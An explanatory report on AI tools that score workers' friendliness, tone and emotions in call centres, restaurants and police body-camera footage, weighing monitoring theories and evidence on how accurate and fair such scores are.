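# AI assessment of workers' demeanour and conduct

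## What these systems measure and how the scores are used

AI systems that assess workers' demeanour rate how employees sound, look and behave towards customers and colleagues, scoring qualities such as friendliness, attention, professionalism and hostility. Depending on the product, they analyse phone calls, headset audio, video of faces or written messages, and send the results to a supervisor, the worker or both. Call centres use them heavily. Restaurants, legal-services firms and offices have begun to try them, and some police forces run similar software on body-camera recordings.

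Two broader terms cover the practice. Electronic performance monitoring means using technology to observe, record and analyse what workers do on the job, from keystrokes to conversations. Algorithmic management means using software to assign, direct, evaluate or discipline workers, wholly or in part. A supervisor who plays back recordings and forms an opinion is using electronic performance monitoring but not algorithmic management. Pannini and Benassi (2026) recall in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that call-centre software in the late 1990s already recorded agents and routed their calls, but supervisors still judged performance. A demeanour score, meaning a number or label that an AI system gives to a worker's manner, shifts part of that judgement to software. Some demeanour scores depend on emotion inference, which is guessing what a person feels from face,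 voice, text or body signals. Others are based on little more than a count of polite words.

### One call, from recording to supervisor

Suppose a man rings a legal-services firm about his late mother's will and talks to an adviser for twelve minutes. The phone system records only sound: two voices, the pauses between them and some background noise. Nobody has judged anything yet, and in many firms the recording would once have stayed in storage unless a supervisor happened to pick it out.

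A speech-recognition program then turns the audio into text and marks which lines belong to the adviser. The transcript is an estimate, since a bad line or an unfamiliar accent can produce wrong words. It also leaves out most of what people mean by tone. "I'm sorry for your loss" appears as the same text whether the adviser says it with feeling or mutters it while typing.

The transcript goes to a language model, a program that generates text in response to written instructions, together with a checklist that the employer or the software vendor wrote. Some items ask about facts, such as whether the adviser confirmed the caller's identity or stated the fee, and anyone can check the answers in the transcript. Other items ask whether the adviser showed empathy or sounded professional. For those, the model has to infer from the words how a caller, such as a grieving man, would have taken them,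 although the caller has given no opinion. It returns a pass or a fail for each item, perhaps with a line of explanation.

The total score depends a good deal on how the items are weighted. Suppose the checklist has 50 items, 44 about facts and procedure and six about manner, and the adviser passes all 44 and two of the six. If every item counts equally, the score is 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent. If the employer counts manner items triple, the score is 50 out of 62, or 81 per cent. With a pass mark of 85 per cent, the same call passes under the first scheme and fails under the second.

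Finally, the score appears on a dashboard beside the adviser's name, along with colleagues' scores. The supervisor sees a percentage and perhaps a red marker. The supervisor can still open the recording, but scoring every call is attractive because no one has to listen to them all. Callers don't see the score. Advisers may see it, with or without the reasons for it, or may not see it at all.

Whether the adviser can do anything about a wrong score depends on contestability, a worker's practical ability to learn of a judgment, see its grounds, challenge it before a person with authority and have it changed. All four parts are necessary. For example, an adviser who knows about the 81 per cent but not the triple weighting cannot make the most useful objection. In the British telecoms and finance call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, some agents could ask a manager to review a badly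 scored call, while others found it hard to get a review. Many managers also seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, which makes a review less effective even when agents can get one.

### Five kinds of product

The imaginary call above used a transcript, but voice-tone software analyses the sound itself. The American insurer MetLife adopted such a system from Cogito, a Boston company. In an award entry published by Qorus (2018), MetLife described the software as helping phone staff to be "more confident and empathetic". The program tracks tone, pitch, word frequency and hundreds of other factors, according to a press account reproduced by Best Practice AI, a collection of business case studies. When an agent responds too slowly, or sounds bored or rushed, a notice on the agent's screen suggests a change. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*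 reports that a coffee cup appears if the agent sounds tired.

Besides cueing agents during calls, these systems keep records for managers. Magzter's *Need to Make a Decision Ask the Machine* describes a system that tracks and scores interactions so that managers can look up who on their team may need improvement. Cogito's sales page, *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents*, also offers supervisors a live dashboard. According to the press account, MetLife used the software in ten of its American call centres, where managers credited it with a 13 per cent improvement in customer satisfaction. It is harder to tell how widely MetLife uses it now. Susan Podlogar, a MetLife executive, spoke of "an early experiment" in a 2023 interview with Insigniam, whereas Tech Brew's 2026 article treats the monitoring as current.

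Burger King's voice assistant, "Patty", processes what restaurant staff say into their headsets. It is built on an OpenAI model and answers questions about recipes and warns managers when stock runs low. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports, based on the company's announcement, that Patty can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. Burger King told Restaurant Dive that the tool analyses drive-through audio for order accuracy and "coaching insights".

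The company's accounts of the friendliness feature are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson told Inc. that the assistant "is not designed to track or evaluate employees saying specific words or phrases", and that some pilot restaurants had explored key words only in aggregate. But in a company video, which Sherry describes in *Burger King's New AI Assistant Is Designed to Be Helpful*, Patty's voice tells a manager that "the team's friendliness scores were the highest this week". The parent company's investor release, Restaurant Brands International's *RBI Reaffirms Growth Algorithm* (2026), lists "compliance tracking" among the tool's functions but doesn't mention friendliness. On the same day, the parent company's executive chairman, Patrick Doyle, spoke to investors with some enthusiasm about little reminders of courtesy. BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada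 later this year* (2026) quotes him asking, "Are they being friendly?"

Most likely, the software produces a friendliness score for a team and Burger King does not present it as a rating of individuals. That distinction matters less in a small restaurant. If one person takes the drive-through orders for a whole shift, a manager with hourly scores and the staff rota could work out whose they are. In February 2026 Burger King was piloting the system in 500 American restaurants and planned to extend it to all its American restaurants by the end of the year. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) still described the 500-restaurant pilot in October.

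Call grading, the type in the worked example, is in use at Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group. A whistleblower told the Guardian that the firm uses a system from OpenAI to assess more than 50 aspects of each call, award a percentage and give managers pass and fail scores. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, reports both this account and the company's reply. Co-op confirms that AI reviews all its customer conversations. It says it does this to keep service consistent, coach staff and meet its obligations to the solicitors' regulator, and that it had received no formal complaints. According to Tech Times UK, the operation involved dozens of staff and had been running for a couple of months.

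MorphCast analyses faces on video calls and has an extension for Zoom. Ellen Cushing, a writer for the Atlantic, ran it on her own face during a meeting with her boss. It labelled her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient", according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. The system measures the movement of facial muscles and infers emotions from it, though "determined" could also describe personality. Cushing's test shows what the product outputs, but it doesn't show how many employers use it on their staff. The company moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the European Union banned most emotion AI at work.

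Aware connects to the workplace chat program Slack and monitors the text of employees' messages for what Tech Brew quotes as "sentiment and toxicity". Sentiment analysis sorts text by how positive or negative the wording is, and toxicity detection looks for insults, threats and similar language. Both can misclassify affectionate swearing between colleagues. As with MorphCast, the coverage is stronger evidence that the product is on sale than of how any particular employer uses it.

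### Act, manner and character

These products use different sensors, but a more important difference is whether a score describes the worker's acts, manner or character. An act is something the worker did or failed to do at a given moment, such as greeting the caller. Manner is how the worker did it, such as warmly or curtly. Character is what sort of person the worker is, such as a hostile one.

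Claims about what an agent said, how they sounded and what kind of person they are need different evidence. A recording shows whether the agent said hello, so the agent can use it to rebut a claim that they didn't. Two fair-minded listeners can disagree about whether the hello was warm, and the customer may agree with neither. No recording can show whether the agent is a hostile person, because that is a claim about conduct over years and in places the employer never sees. To rebut it, the agent would need evidence about their whole life.

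Scores tend to move along this scale from acts towards manner, and Burger King's tool has begun to do so. The software detects words, which are acts, but the count is labelled friendliness, which is a manner. NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* quotes Thibault Roux, the company's chief digital officer, as saying that picking key words was "one mechanism that was used to iterate on how to define friendliness". A cashier who recites "thank you" in a flat voice adds to the friendliness figure, while one who jokes with a regular customer and forgets the phrase does not. Grocery Gazette's *Burger King cooks up controversial AI chatbot to monitor ‘friendliness’ in stores* reports that the company is also "iterating" on recognition of tone, which would bring the measurement nearer to manner but make the result harder to check.

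Averaging alone can turn a score for how someone spoke into a judgment of their character. Suppose a dashboard shows that one agent's calls scored low on warmth for six months. The average doesn't show that some callers shouted, that the phone lines kept failing one week, or that this agent handles complaints, so "her calls scored low on warmth" easily becomes "she is cold". The same can happen with chat monitoring. A filter flags messages as toxic, a report sorts the flags by sender, and a manager ends up reading what looks like a list of toxic employees, although the software only classified messages.

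The coffee cup, a voice cue, appears when an agent's voice has certain acoustic features. "Sounds tired" is a fair description of those features. "Is tired" is a guess about the agent's body, which could be wrong if the agent has a cold or a naturally low voice. "Lacks energy" is a remark for an appraisal form. Tests exist for how accurately the software detects a tired-sounding voice, but even a perfectly accurate measure of tone would not support the conclusion that the agent lacks energy.

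Simpler monitoring without emotion software produces similar mistakes. UnitedHealth marked down social workers for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients, according to a 2022 New York Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The system had correctly recorded that they were not typing.

### Coaching and discipline from the same data

Almost every company covered in this report describes its tool as a coach. Developmental use means using a score only to help the worker learn, while evaluative use means using it for pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The same score can be put to either use, depending on who can see it, how long the employer keeps it and which decisions it may be used for.

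If a Cogito cue tells an agent to slow down and then disappears, it can hardly be used for anything but learning. If the system also stores a score for the call under the agent's name, managers can use that score to judge the agent's performance. Coaching gives them a reason to store scores, because a manager with thirty agents and little time wants to know which of them to coach. A list of the agents who most need help ranks them in the same order as a list of the worst performers. Co-op uses its data for several purposes. The company speaks of support and development, while the Guardian reported that managers use the scores to analyse performance and that the firm uses the data partly to find ways of increasing sales.

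Pannini and Benassi note that analysing every call makes it easier to spot recurring problems and the training needed to address them. Union representatives they interviewed across eight British call centres also said that sentiment-related measures can affect the variable part of pay by up to 40 per cent. That figure is a maximum and rests on the representatives' testimony, but it is enough to change how an agent takes a coaching remark. Developers and managers typically reassured agents that the software analysed only the technical content of the conversation. Many of the representatives doubted this, and agents who cannot see the criteria cannot check.

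Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, here discipline instead of feedback. It happens when an employer introduces call scores as coaching and a manager later searches eight months of them to build a case for dismissal. An employer who announces on the first day that the scores will inform both training and bonuses may be making a bad decision, but that isn't function creep. Firms with no plan for their data are especially exposed, because there is no original purpose to hold a manager to. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, says in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* that many workplaces collect data simply because they have the technology, and end up with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere".

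Employers have a reasonable case for not completely separating the use of scores for coaching from their use in discipline. When supervisors sampled a few calls, one bad afternoon could distort an agent's whole review, so an average over all calls is fairer in that respect. A firm that gives legal advice also has duties to its clients. If coaching scores lead it to discover that an adviser keeps telling bereaved families the wrong thing about probate, it can't treat this only as a training matter and leave the adviser on the phones. That argument is strongest for specific acts, such as giving wrong advice, because the recording shows the error and the adviser can respond to it. It is much weaker as a reason to discipline someone over a low average score for warmth.

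## What theories of monitoring predict

Employers who score every call expect the scores to change how people behave. Economists and sociologists studied the effects of monitoring long before the software existed, and they disagree about them. Some argue that closer review deters misconduct, others that it reduces workers' goodwill or shifts their effort towards whatever the employer counts. Another group focuses less on effort than on who gains control.

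### Deterrence

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to act in its interest without seeing everything the agent does. It typically assumes that workers dislike effort and weigh consequences. Suppose such a worker in a call centre can skip a tedious identity check. Skipping it is worth 1 to the worker, and the penalty if caught is 20. If supervisors review 2 per cent of calls, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than 1, so the worker skips the check. If software reviews every call, the expected penalty is 20, so the worker does the check. The same calculation applies to snapping at a customer, if the relief of doing so is worth 1.

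The break-even point in this example is a review rate of 5 per cent. Reviewing much more than that adds nothing, because the worker has already stopped. An employer could sample 6 per cent of calls and keep the penalty at 20, or review every call and cut the penalty to 2. Agency theory gives no reason to combine total review with harsh punishment, although an employer with cheap software may well end up with both, since the theory also predicts that employers will monitor more as monitoring gets cheaper. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $11.67 for AI to grade all the writing in their experiment, and $6,480 for graduate students to do the same job.

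The calculation also assumes that review catches the offence and nothing else. Deterrence depends on the gap between the expected penalties for bad and good behaviour. Suppose that software flags 30 per cent of curt calls but also 26 per cent of polite ones. With full review and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 6 for a curt call and 5.2 for a polite one. Being polite reduces the expected penalty by only 0.8, which is less than the 1 gained by being curt, so full review fails to deter curtness while polite workers still lose an average of 5.2 a call. Deterrence is therefore a much better argument for scoring whether an adviser stated the fee than for scoring warmth.

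### Distrust

Real agents make some efforts that nobody checks, such as staying on the line with a confused caller after the formal business is over, whereas the worker in that calculation makes an effort only when someone might check. Frey (1993) argued in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* that tighter monitoring can reduce this kind of effort. Where employer and worker have a psychological contract, an unwritten understanding about how each will treat the other, the worker sees closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and gives less in return. Economists call this crowding out, because outside pressure displaces a motive the worker already had.

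In Frey's account, monitoring can raise effort through discipline and lower it through crowding out. Discipline probably has the stronger effect where the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market, and crowding out where it is personal. AI scoring fits neither description neatly, because the software is impersonal but the team leader who uses the dashboard may see the agent every day. Frey's argument implies that agents will resent the scores more when they think their team leader wanted them than when they blame a distant head office.

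Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) tested the deterrence argument in a field experiment in call centres, where monitoring rates changed for reasons unconnected with the workers' own conduct. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) reports that the results confirmed the existence of "rational cheaters", workers who take advantage when the odds of detection fall. Workers who thought the employer was fair did not respond to the change. This is a problem for simple deterrence, but it is not crowding out, which would require those workers to try less hard when monitoring rose.

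Dickinson and Villeval looked for that drop in a laboratory. They recruited 182 students in Lyon and made half of them principals and half agents. The agent had one minute to uncover a hidden curve on a screen by clicking, with a target height of 75. Clicking fast lost the agent points, and reaching 75 took about 20 points on average. The agent earned 100 if the result met the target or escaped an audit, 60 if an audit found a height of at least 40 but below 75, and 20 if it found less. An agent who stopped at 40 therefore saved about 20 and risked losing 40, so a purely selfish agent would aim for 75 only when the chance of an audit reached one half. The principal chose that chance in steps of a tenth and paid for anything above 0.2. (These figures come from the 2004 working paper. The journal version followed in 2008.)

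The researchers varied how well the pair knew each other and what the principal stood to gain. For ten rounds, each agent faced an anonymous principal drawn at random each round. For another ten, the agent kept the same principal, after the two had spent five minutes introducing themselves. In half the sessions the principal's earnings rose with the agent's output, and in the other half the principal received a flat fee.

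About a quarter of agents reached the target even when there was no chance of an audit, so some effort was voluntary. When the principal profited from output, each 0.1 increase in the probability of an audit raised strangers' output by about 1.09 points. Among acquainted pairs, an opposite effect of 1.10 points cancelled this gain. Acquainted agents produced about 4.3 points more than strangers when there was no chance of an audit, so on these estimates they outperformed strangers until the probability reached roughly 0.4. There was no evidence of crowding out of voluntary effort when the principal earned a flat fee.

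This is only narrow support for Frey. Tighter auditing did not improve the acquainted agents' work, but it did not make it worse overall. The result also depends on a regression that explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in output, and a plain comparison of average output found no significant difference between acquainted pairs and strangers. Finally, every audit measured the height exactly, whereas a score for warmth cannot be exact.

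The flat-fee result is perhaps the most useful one for employers. Dickinson and Villeval suggest that agents saw no selfish motive in a principal who had nothing to gain from their effort. Workers may likewise see less selfishness in a firm that reviews calls to protect clients from bad legal advice than in one that reviews them to increase sales. Co-op Legal Services gives client protection as the reason for its scoring, while the Guardian reported a sales motive.

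Principals rarely trusted their agents, choosing not to audit in only 53 of 1,820 rounds. In acquainted pairs, principals who did not audit earned about 93 points on average, against 68 for those who set the audit probability above one half. The comparison is fragile because so few principals chose not to audit, and some of them may have had agents who had already proved reliable.

### Effort follows the score

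Both arguments so far treat effort as a single quantity that rises or falls. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, some easier to measure than others. They cite a dispute over paying teachers by test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking and focus on what the tests covered.

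For example, a phone agent might have ten units of effort to split on each call between solving the caller's problem and scripted courtesy. Each unit spent on the problem is worth 3 to the caller. The first two units of courtesy, perhaps a greeting and an apology, are worth 4 each, and any more, such as repeating the caller's name, are worth nothing. The best split for the caller is eight units on the problem and two on courtesy, worth 24 + 8 = 32.

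Now suppose the employer installs software that awards one point per unit of courtesy but does not measure whether the agent solved anything, and pays a bonus for a score of 6. The agent moves four units of effort from problem-solving to courtesy. The courtesy score triples and the value to the caller falls to 12 + 8 = 20. Extra effort prompted by the bonus would help, but total effort would have to rise from ten units to 14 to make the caller as well off as before.

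In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the worker's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage, x is measured performance and α is how strongly pay responds to it. When the employer can measure one task but not the other, and the worker does some of both, the best α for the measured task is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets when the worker does more of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, and a valuable unmeasured task lowers the best reward, sometimes to zero or below. Noise in the measure also shrinks the reward.

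If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the case for the reward is stronger. That case therefore depends largely on whether friendliness takes time away from solving the problem or helps a frightened caller explain it. Recited phrases seem more likely to take time away and patient listening to help, but this is a guess about particular jobs, not something the formula implies.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give courtesy as one example of something hard to measure. A homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time, but nobody can measure the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or advice. If those unmeasured qualities are essential, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. Sellers of demeanour scores in effect offer to make courtesy measurable. If they succeed, the model supports their case,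 because measuring one duty well makes it safer to reward the others. If the software only counts phrases, the employer has the problem in the ten-unit example. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the rest to another. A call centre might pay bonuses to staff who handle routine address changes and none to those who take bereavement calls.

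Field evidence shows that monitoring can affect work nobody is checking, though not always for the reason in the model. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked only their mistakes. Accuracy improved only when the penalties were harsh. Punctuality, which carried no penalty, fell substantially under both harsh and mild penalties, and theft did not change. Arriving on time hardly competes for attention with identifying coins, and if students had shifted their effort towards what was rewarded, punctuality should have fallen most under the harsh penalties. Frey's explanation, that monitoring itself causes offence, fits the lateness better.

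Ranking workers against each other can also lead to misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covers more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 call-centre workers. Pay based on relative performance raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. The experiment varied pay, not monitoring, so it is more relevant to evaluating workers than to coaching them.

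### Power and lost context

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research from the workers' side. It draws on labour process theory, which sees managers as trying to get the most value out of labour and workers as defending their autonomy and dignity. The review finds that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding. An employer can use a single demeanour product to recommend behaviour through live cues, rate workers with stored scores, and reward them with bonuses tied to those scores.

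Employers also used supervisors and rule books to direct, evaluate and discipline people. Kellogg and colleagues think algorithms are new in that they take in more kinds of data, respond at once and are harder to understand. Companies keep the methods secret, most workers lack the technical training to follow them, and some models are hard even for specialists to interpret. Workers who don't know what the employer has recorded may be unable to appeal against a judgment or supply missing information.

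One case in the review is a warehouse where handheld scanners recorded the time a worker spent searching a bin that turned out not to hold the right item. That time affected the worker's score, and a persistently low score alerted a manager. The manager would see a slow worker without knowing that the item had been missing.

The same thing could happen to the legal adviser on the call about a mother's will. The caller starts to cry, and the adviser says nothing for forty seconds. A colleague at the next desk would understand why. The system records a gap in the transcript, scores it as poor engagement and includes that score in the adviser's monthly average. By the time a manager brings up the average, the adviser may not remember the call. Each step makes the reason for the silence harder to recover, and the adviser has to recover it. On this argument, the adviser has lost something even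 if the scores improve service and nobody's pay changes.

Recordings can also help workers, for instance when a customer falsely accuses an agent of swearing. Supervisors who relied on memory and gossip often knew little about context either. Kellogg and colleagues themselves note that the literature lacks the comparisons with older processes that could settle whether algorithms make biased decisions worse. Many of their cases also come from platforms such as Uber and Upwork, whose workers often cannot reach a human manager. Employees usually can, though that doesn't always help them. At one telecommunications firm in the review, salespeople only superficially followed recommendations they could not understand, and the company eventually fired many of them.

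### Observations that would separate the theories

Pooled studies of monitoring report the change in average performance, which does little to show which theory is right, because a gain among workers who used to cut corners can hide a loss of goodwill among the rest. If monitoring works by deterrence, the improvement should come mainly from the workers who used to cut corners, and it should fade when the employer removes the penalty. An equal improvement when the employer uses the assessments only to help workers develop would be evidence against deterrence and suggest that workers were learning from the feedback.

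If Frey is right, unscored help, such as covering for a colleague, should drop as soon as monitoring begins, before any money depends on it, and should drop more in teams that know their manager well. If those teams kept helping as before, or if help dropped just as much in teams that didn't know their manager, Frey's explanation would be wrong.

To test the multitask argument, a researcher has to measure something the score leaves out, such as how often callers ring back about the same problem. If courtesy and solving callers' problems compete for a worker's effort, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that repeat calls will rise along with the courtesy score, and rise further with a bigger bonus. If callers' problems get solved more often as the courtesy score rises, the two tasks help each other and rewarding courtesy does less harm than the critics fear.

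The argument about power is the hardest to test with performance data because it fits almost any result. Its supporters can treat compliance as evidence of control and slacking off as evidence of resistance. Its predictions about disputes are more exact. Workers should find it harder to see why they were judged as they were, and managers should correct fewer wrong judgments after hearing a worker's explanation. A researcher could test this by comparing the same firm before and after it started scoring every call. If agents with access to their recordings won a larger share of disputes than they did when a supervisor's memory was the main evidence, scoring would have strengthened their position in that firm.

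## Tests of whether the scores are accurate

Software that flags polite calls almost as often as curt ones gives workers little reason to be polite, so the case for scoring depends heavily on how often the scores are right. To validate a demeanour score, researchers check it against an independent standard, which may be the judgment of trained observers, the worker's own report, or a later outcome such as a complaint. They can also check whether errors affect different groups of workers equally, because a low average error can hide a high one for a minority.

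A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the software scored the legal adviser's silence with a crying caller as poor engagement. Two trained coders who read the transcript might agree with that score, while the adviser says she was listening carefully and the caller later hires the firm. The score would then match the coders' judgment but conflict with the adviser's account and the outcome, and a vendor could truthfully publish only the coders' judgment.

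### Faces and feelings

Much of the research on emotion inference concerns faces. Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, reviewed whether people make the faces commonly associated with emotions, such as a scowl in anger or a smile in happiness. The largest pooled analysis in the review covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with rates for individual emotions from 11 to 35 per cent. The review treats a rate of 20 to 40 per cent as weak evidence and 70 per cent or more as strong.

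People are widely reported to scowl in about 35 per cent of angry episodes. The figure appears in a later essay by Barrett, Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, which limits it to urban cultures and counts people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. The text of the 2019 review gives 35 per cent as the top of the range for six emotions and doesn't say which emotion it belongs to. Barrett put the figure lower, at about 25 per cent, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30 per cent.

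*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) helps to explain the spread. Across the six emotions, people showed the full expected expression in 13 per cent of cases, and the full or partial expression in 23 per cent. The match was closest for disgust, not anger. For anger, roughly a quarter to a third, counting partial scowls, is a safer summary than 35 per cent.

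A manager looking at a dashboard wants to know how often a scowl means anger, which is also different from how often angry people scowl. *What's Not Written on Your Face* confuses the two when it reports that a scowl indicates anger only 30 per cent of the time. Calculating how often a scowl means anger requires knowing how often people scowl when they are concentrating or confused, and Barrett and colleagues found that most published studies don't report this. Smiles have a similar problem. In two field studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the full smile, with raised cheeks, that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than how happy the fighter reported being, and sales staff interact with customers all day.

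*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that their data show a substantial association, larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. This is a fair point about the science, but it helps an employer much less. Durán and Fernández-Dols put the correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of the expected facial expression at .30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, a manager who used the face to guess whether a worker felt an emotion more or less strongly than the typical person would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

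Even professional actors vary in the faces they make for the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to written scenes, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions. Viewers' judgments of the emotion also changed with the scene. The study used still photographs, and moving faces might carry more information.

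Software can misidentify facial movements, which adds to the uncertainty about what those movements mean. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs matched expert coders on individual muscle movements more than 90 per cent of the time when people posed in good light and faced the camera. In a 2017 contest using less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 per cent. Le Mau's team relied on human coders because the software consistently misread certain movements. Programs have probably improved since, but detecting a lowered eyebrow more accurately doesn't show that the person is angry. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe in *The emotion–facial expression link* that developers of several automatic tools have taken the link between expression and emotion for granted, while psychologists still dispute it.

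The worker's own report is an imperfect standard too, because people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to describe it. Most call scoring nominally avoids this problem by rating manner instead of feeling. That distinction matters more to vendors now that the European Union bans most emotion inference at work.

### Respect in police footage

Police body camera footage is good for testing manner scoring because departments hold many recordings and researchers have already had people rate some of them. A Stanford team had people rate excerpts from traffic stop transcripts for respectfulness, then built a model that attached weights to words and phrases. Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach* reports that voicing concern for the driver scored as highly respectful and using the driver's first name as less so. Because the model learned from the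 ratings, its agreement with similar raters shows that it reproduces the ratings well, not that the ratings are right.

The Stanford researchers also tested officers' language against an outcome. They looked at the first 45 words the officer spoke in 577 stops of Black drivers. Stops were more likely to end in handcuffing, a search or an arrest when those words included orders but no reason for the stop. This is better evidence than agreement between raters, although an officer who already suspects the driver may be quicker both to give orders and to make an arrest. For a call centre, the equivalent test would be whether calls with low warmth scores lead to more complaints. An improvement in customer satisfaction after a firm installs the software, such as the one MetLife's managers reported, doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because the live cues could help agents even if the stored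 scores were wrong.

Two studies compared human coders with TrustStat, a commercial program from Polis Solutions that analyses speech, words and video. *Artificial intelligence in police research* revisits a trial in Virginia Beach in which officers were randomly assigned to receive de-escalation training immediately or a year later. Human coders had recorded specific behaviours in hundreds of video clips. The researchers ran the same footage through TrustStat, which rated respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport without data on who had taken the training. The correlations between some of the human and AI measures were as follows.

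| What human coders recorded | AI score for respect | AI score for calm | AI score for tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer tried to start a conversation | .11 | .13 | .09 |
| Officer repeated commands | −.38 | −.35 | −.37 |
| Officer showed empathy | .22 | .22 | .14 |

The correlations run in the expected directions, with officers who repeated commands scoring lower and empathetic officers scoring higher. But the strongest, −.38, means the two measures share only about 14 per cent of their variation, and for empathy and respect the share is about 5 per cent. Some of this mismatch is to be expected, because a count of repeated commands and a general rating of calm are not meant to measure the same thing. Clarity scores moved in the opposite direction, rising when officers issued more commands and falling when coders noted empathy, so a department that rewarded clarity might encourage officers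 to issue more commands.

Both methods showed benefits from the training, but different ones. Human coders found that trained officers started more personal conversations and repeated commands less, with a marginal gain in empathy. TrustStat gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calm and tone. Such scores are useful to a researcher comparing two groups of officers, because random errors largely cancel out, but they don't cancel out in a decision to discipline one officer over one clip. Polis also designed the training, so its software may give higher scores for the habits the training teaches. Outsiders can't check this because the company refused to explain the scoring, citing trade secrets.

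*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, 2026) compared the software TrustStat with 66 people in Dallas: 30 community members, 13 police supervisors, and 23 academics and graduate students. They rated ten videos for procedural justice, which means treating people neutrally and respectfully, letting them have their say and earning their trust. The three groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.49. There was no statistically significant difference, and Dolly concluded that the software's judgments were equivalent to people's.

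That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, and the researchers stretched them to fit the range of the human scores before comparing them, which tends to bring the medians together. Similar medians also don't show that people and software preferred the same videos. Suppose people score five videos 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110, and the software scores them 110, 100, 90, 80 and 70. Both medians are 90, but the software has ranked the videos in reverse order. A correlation would reveal this, but Dolly does not report one. However, a chart of the average scores for each video shows that people and software were fairly close on most of them, so they agreed much more than in this example.

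Still, ten videos is a very small sample, and the academics and police among the raters resembled the people whose ratings had helped train the software.

TrustStat's scores differed most from the human ratings on two videos of people who seemed to be in mental distress and said little or nothing to the officers. For one of them, TrustStat gave the officers 17.2 for participation, meaning how far they drew the person into the conversation, while the three human groups averaged between 11.3 and 11.5. Dolly suggests that the software may be more sensitive to cues of involvement, or that people discounted those cues because of tone and context. If scores are also less accurate for other difficult conversations, a call centre that put its most patient staff on bereavement calls could find that their scores were its least reliable.

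### Errors that fall on some workers more than others

The Dallas researchers chose clear daylight recordings and left out noisy settings, heavy accents and languages other than English. Some of these rules protected the people in the videos or kept the comparison simple, but they also removed the conditions in which speech software is most likely to fail. TrustStat's language models were trained on standard American English and assess local expressions by that standard. Dolly defends this by arguing that the meaning of such expressions varies even within a region. That may be true, but the practice still disadvantages people who use them. Ten videos are far too few to compare error rates by race, gender or disability.

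The average error rate can be low even when the rate for a minority of workers is high. Suppose a call centre has 80 agents whose speech the software handles well and 20 with an accent it handles badly. It wrongly marks 4 per cent of polite calls as curt for the 80, and 12 per cent for the 20. If each agent takes 500 polite calls a month, the overall error rate is 5.6 per cent, but the 80 get about 20 wrong marks each and the 20 get about 60. A list of the agents with the most calls marked as curt would consist largely of people with that accent.

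Disability could have the same effect. A stammer lengthens pauses, and some autistic people speak in an even tone that software may score as bored. These are reasons to test the software, but they don't establish an error rate. UMSI's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) describes a survey in which 36 per cent of workers worried that employers would accept wrong inferences without question. The survey is evidence of distrust but doesn't show how often the inferences are wrong.

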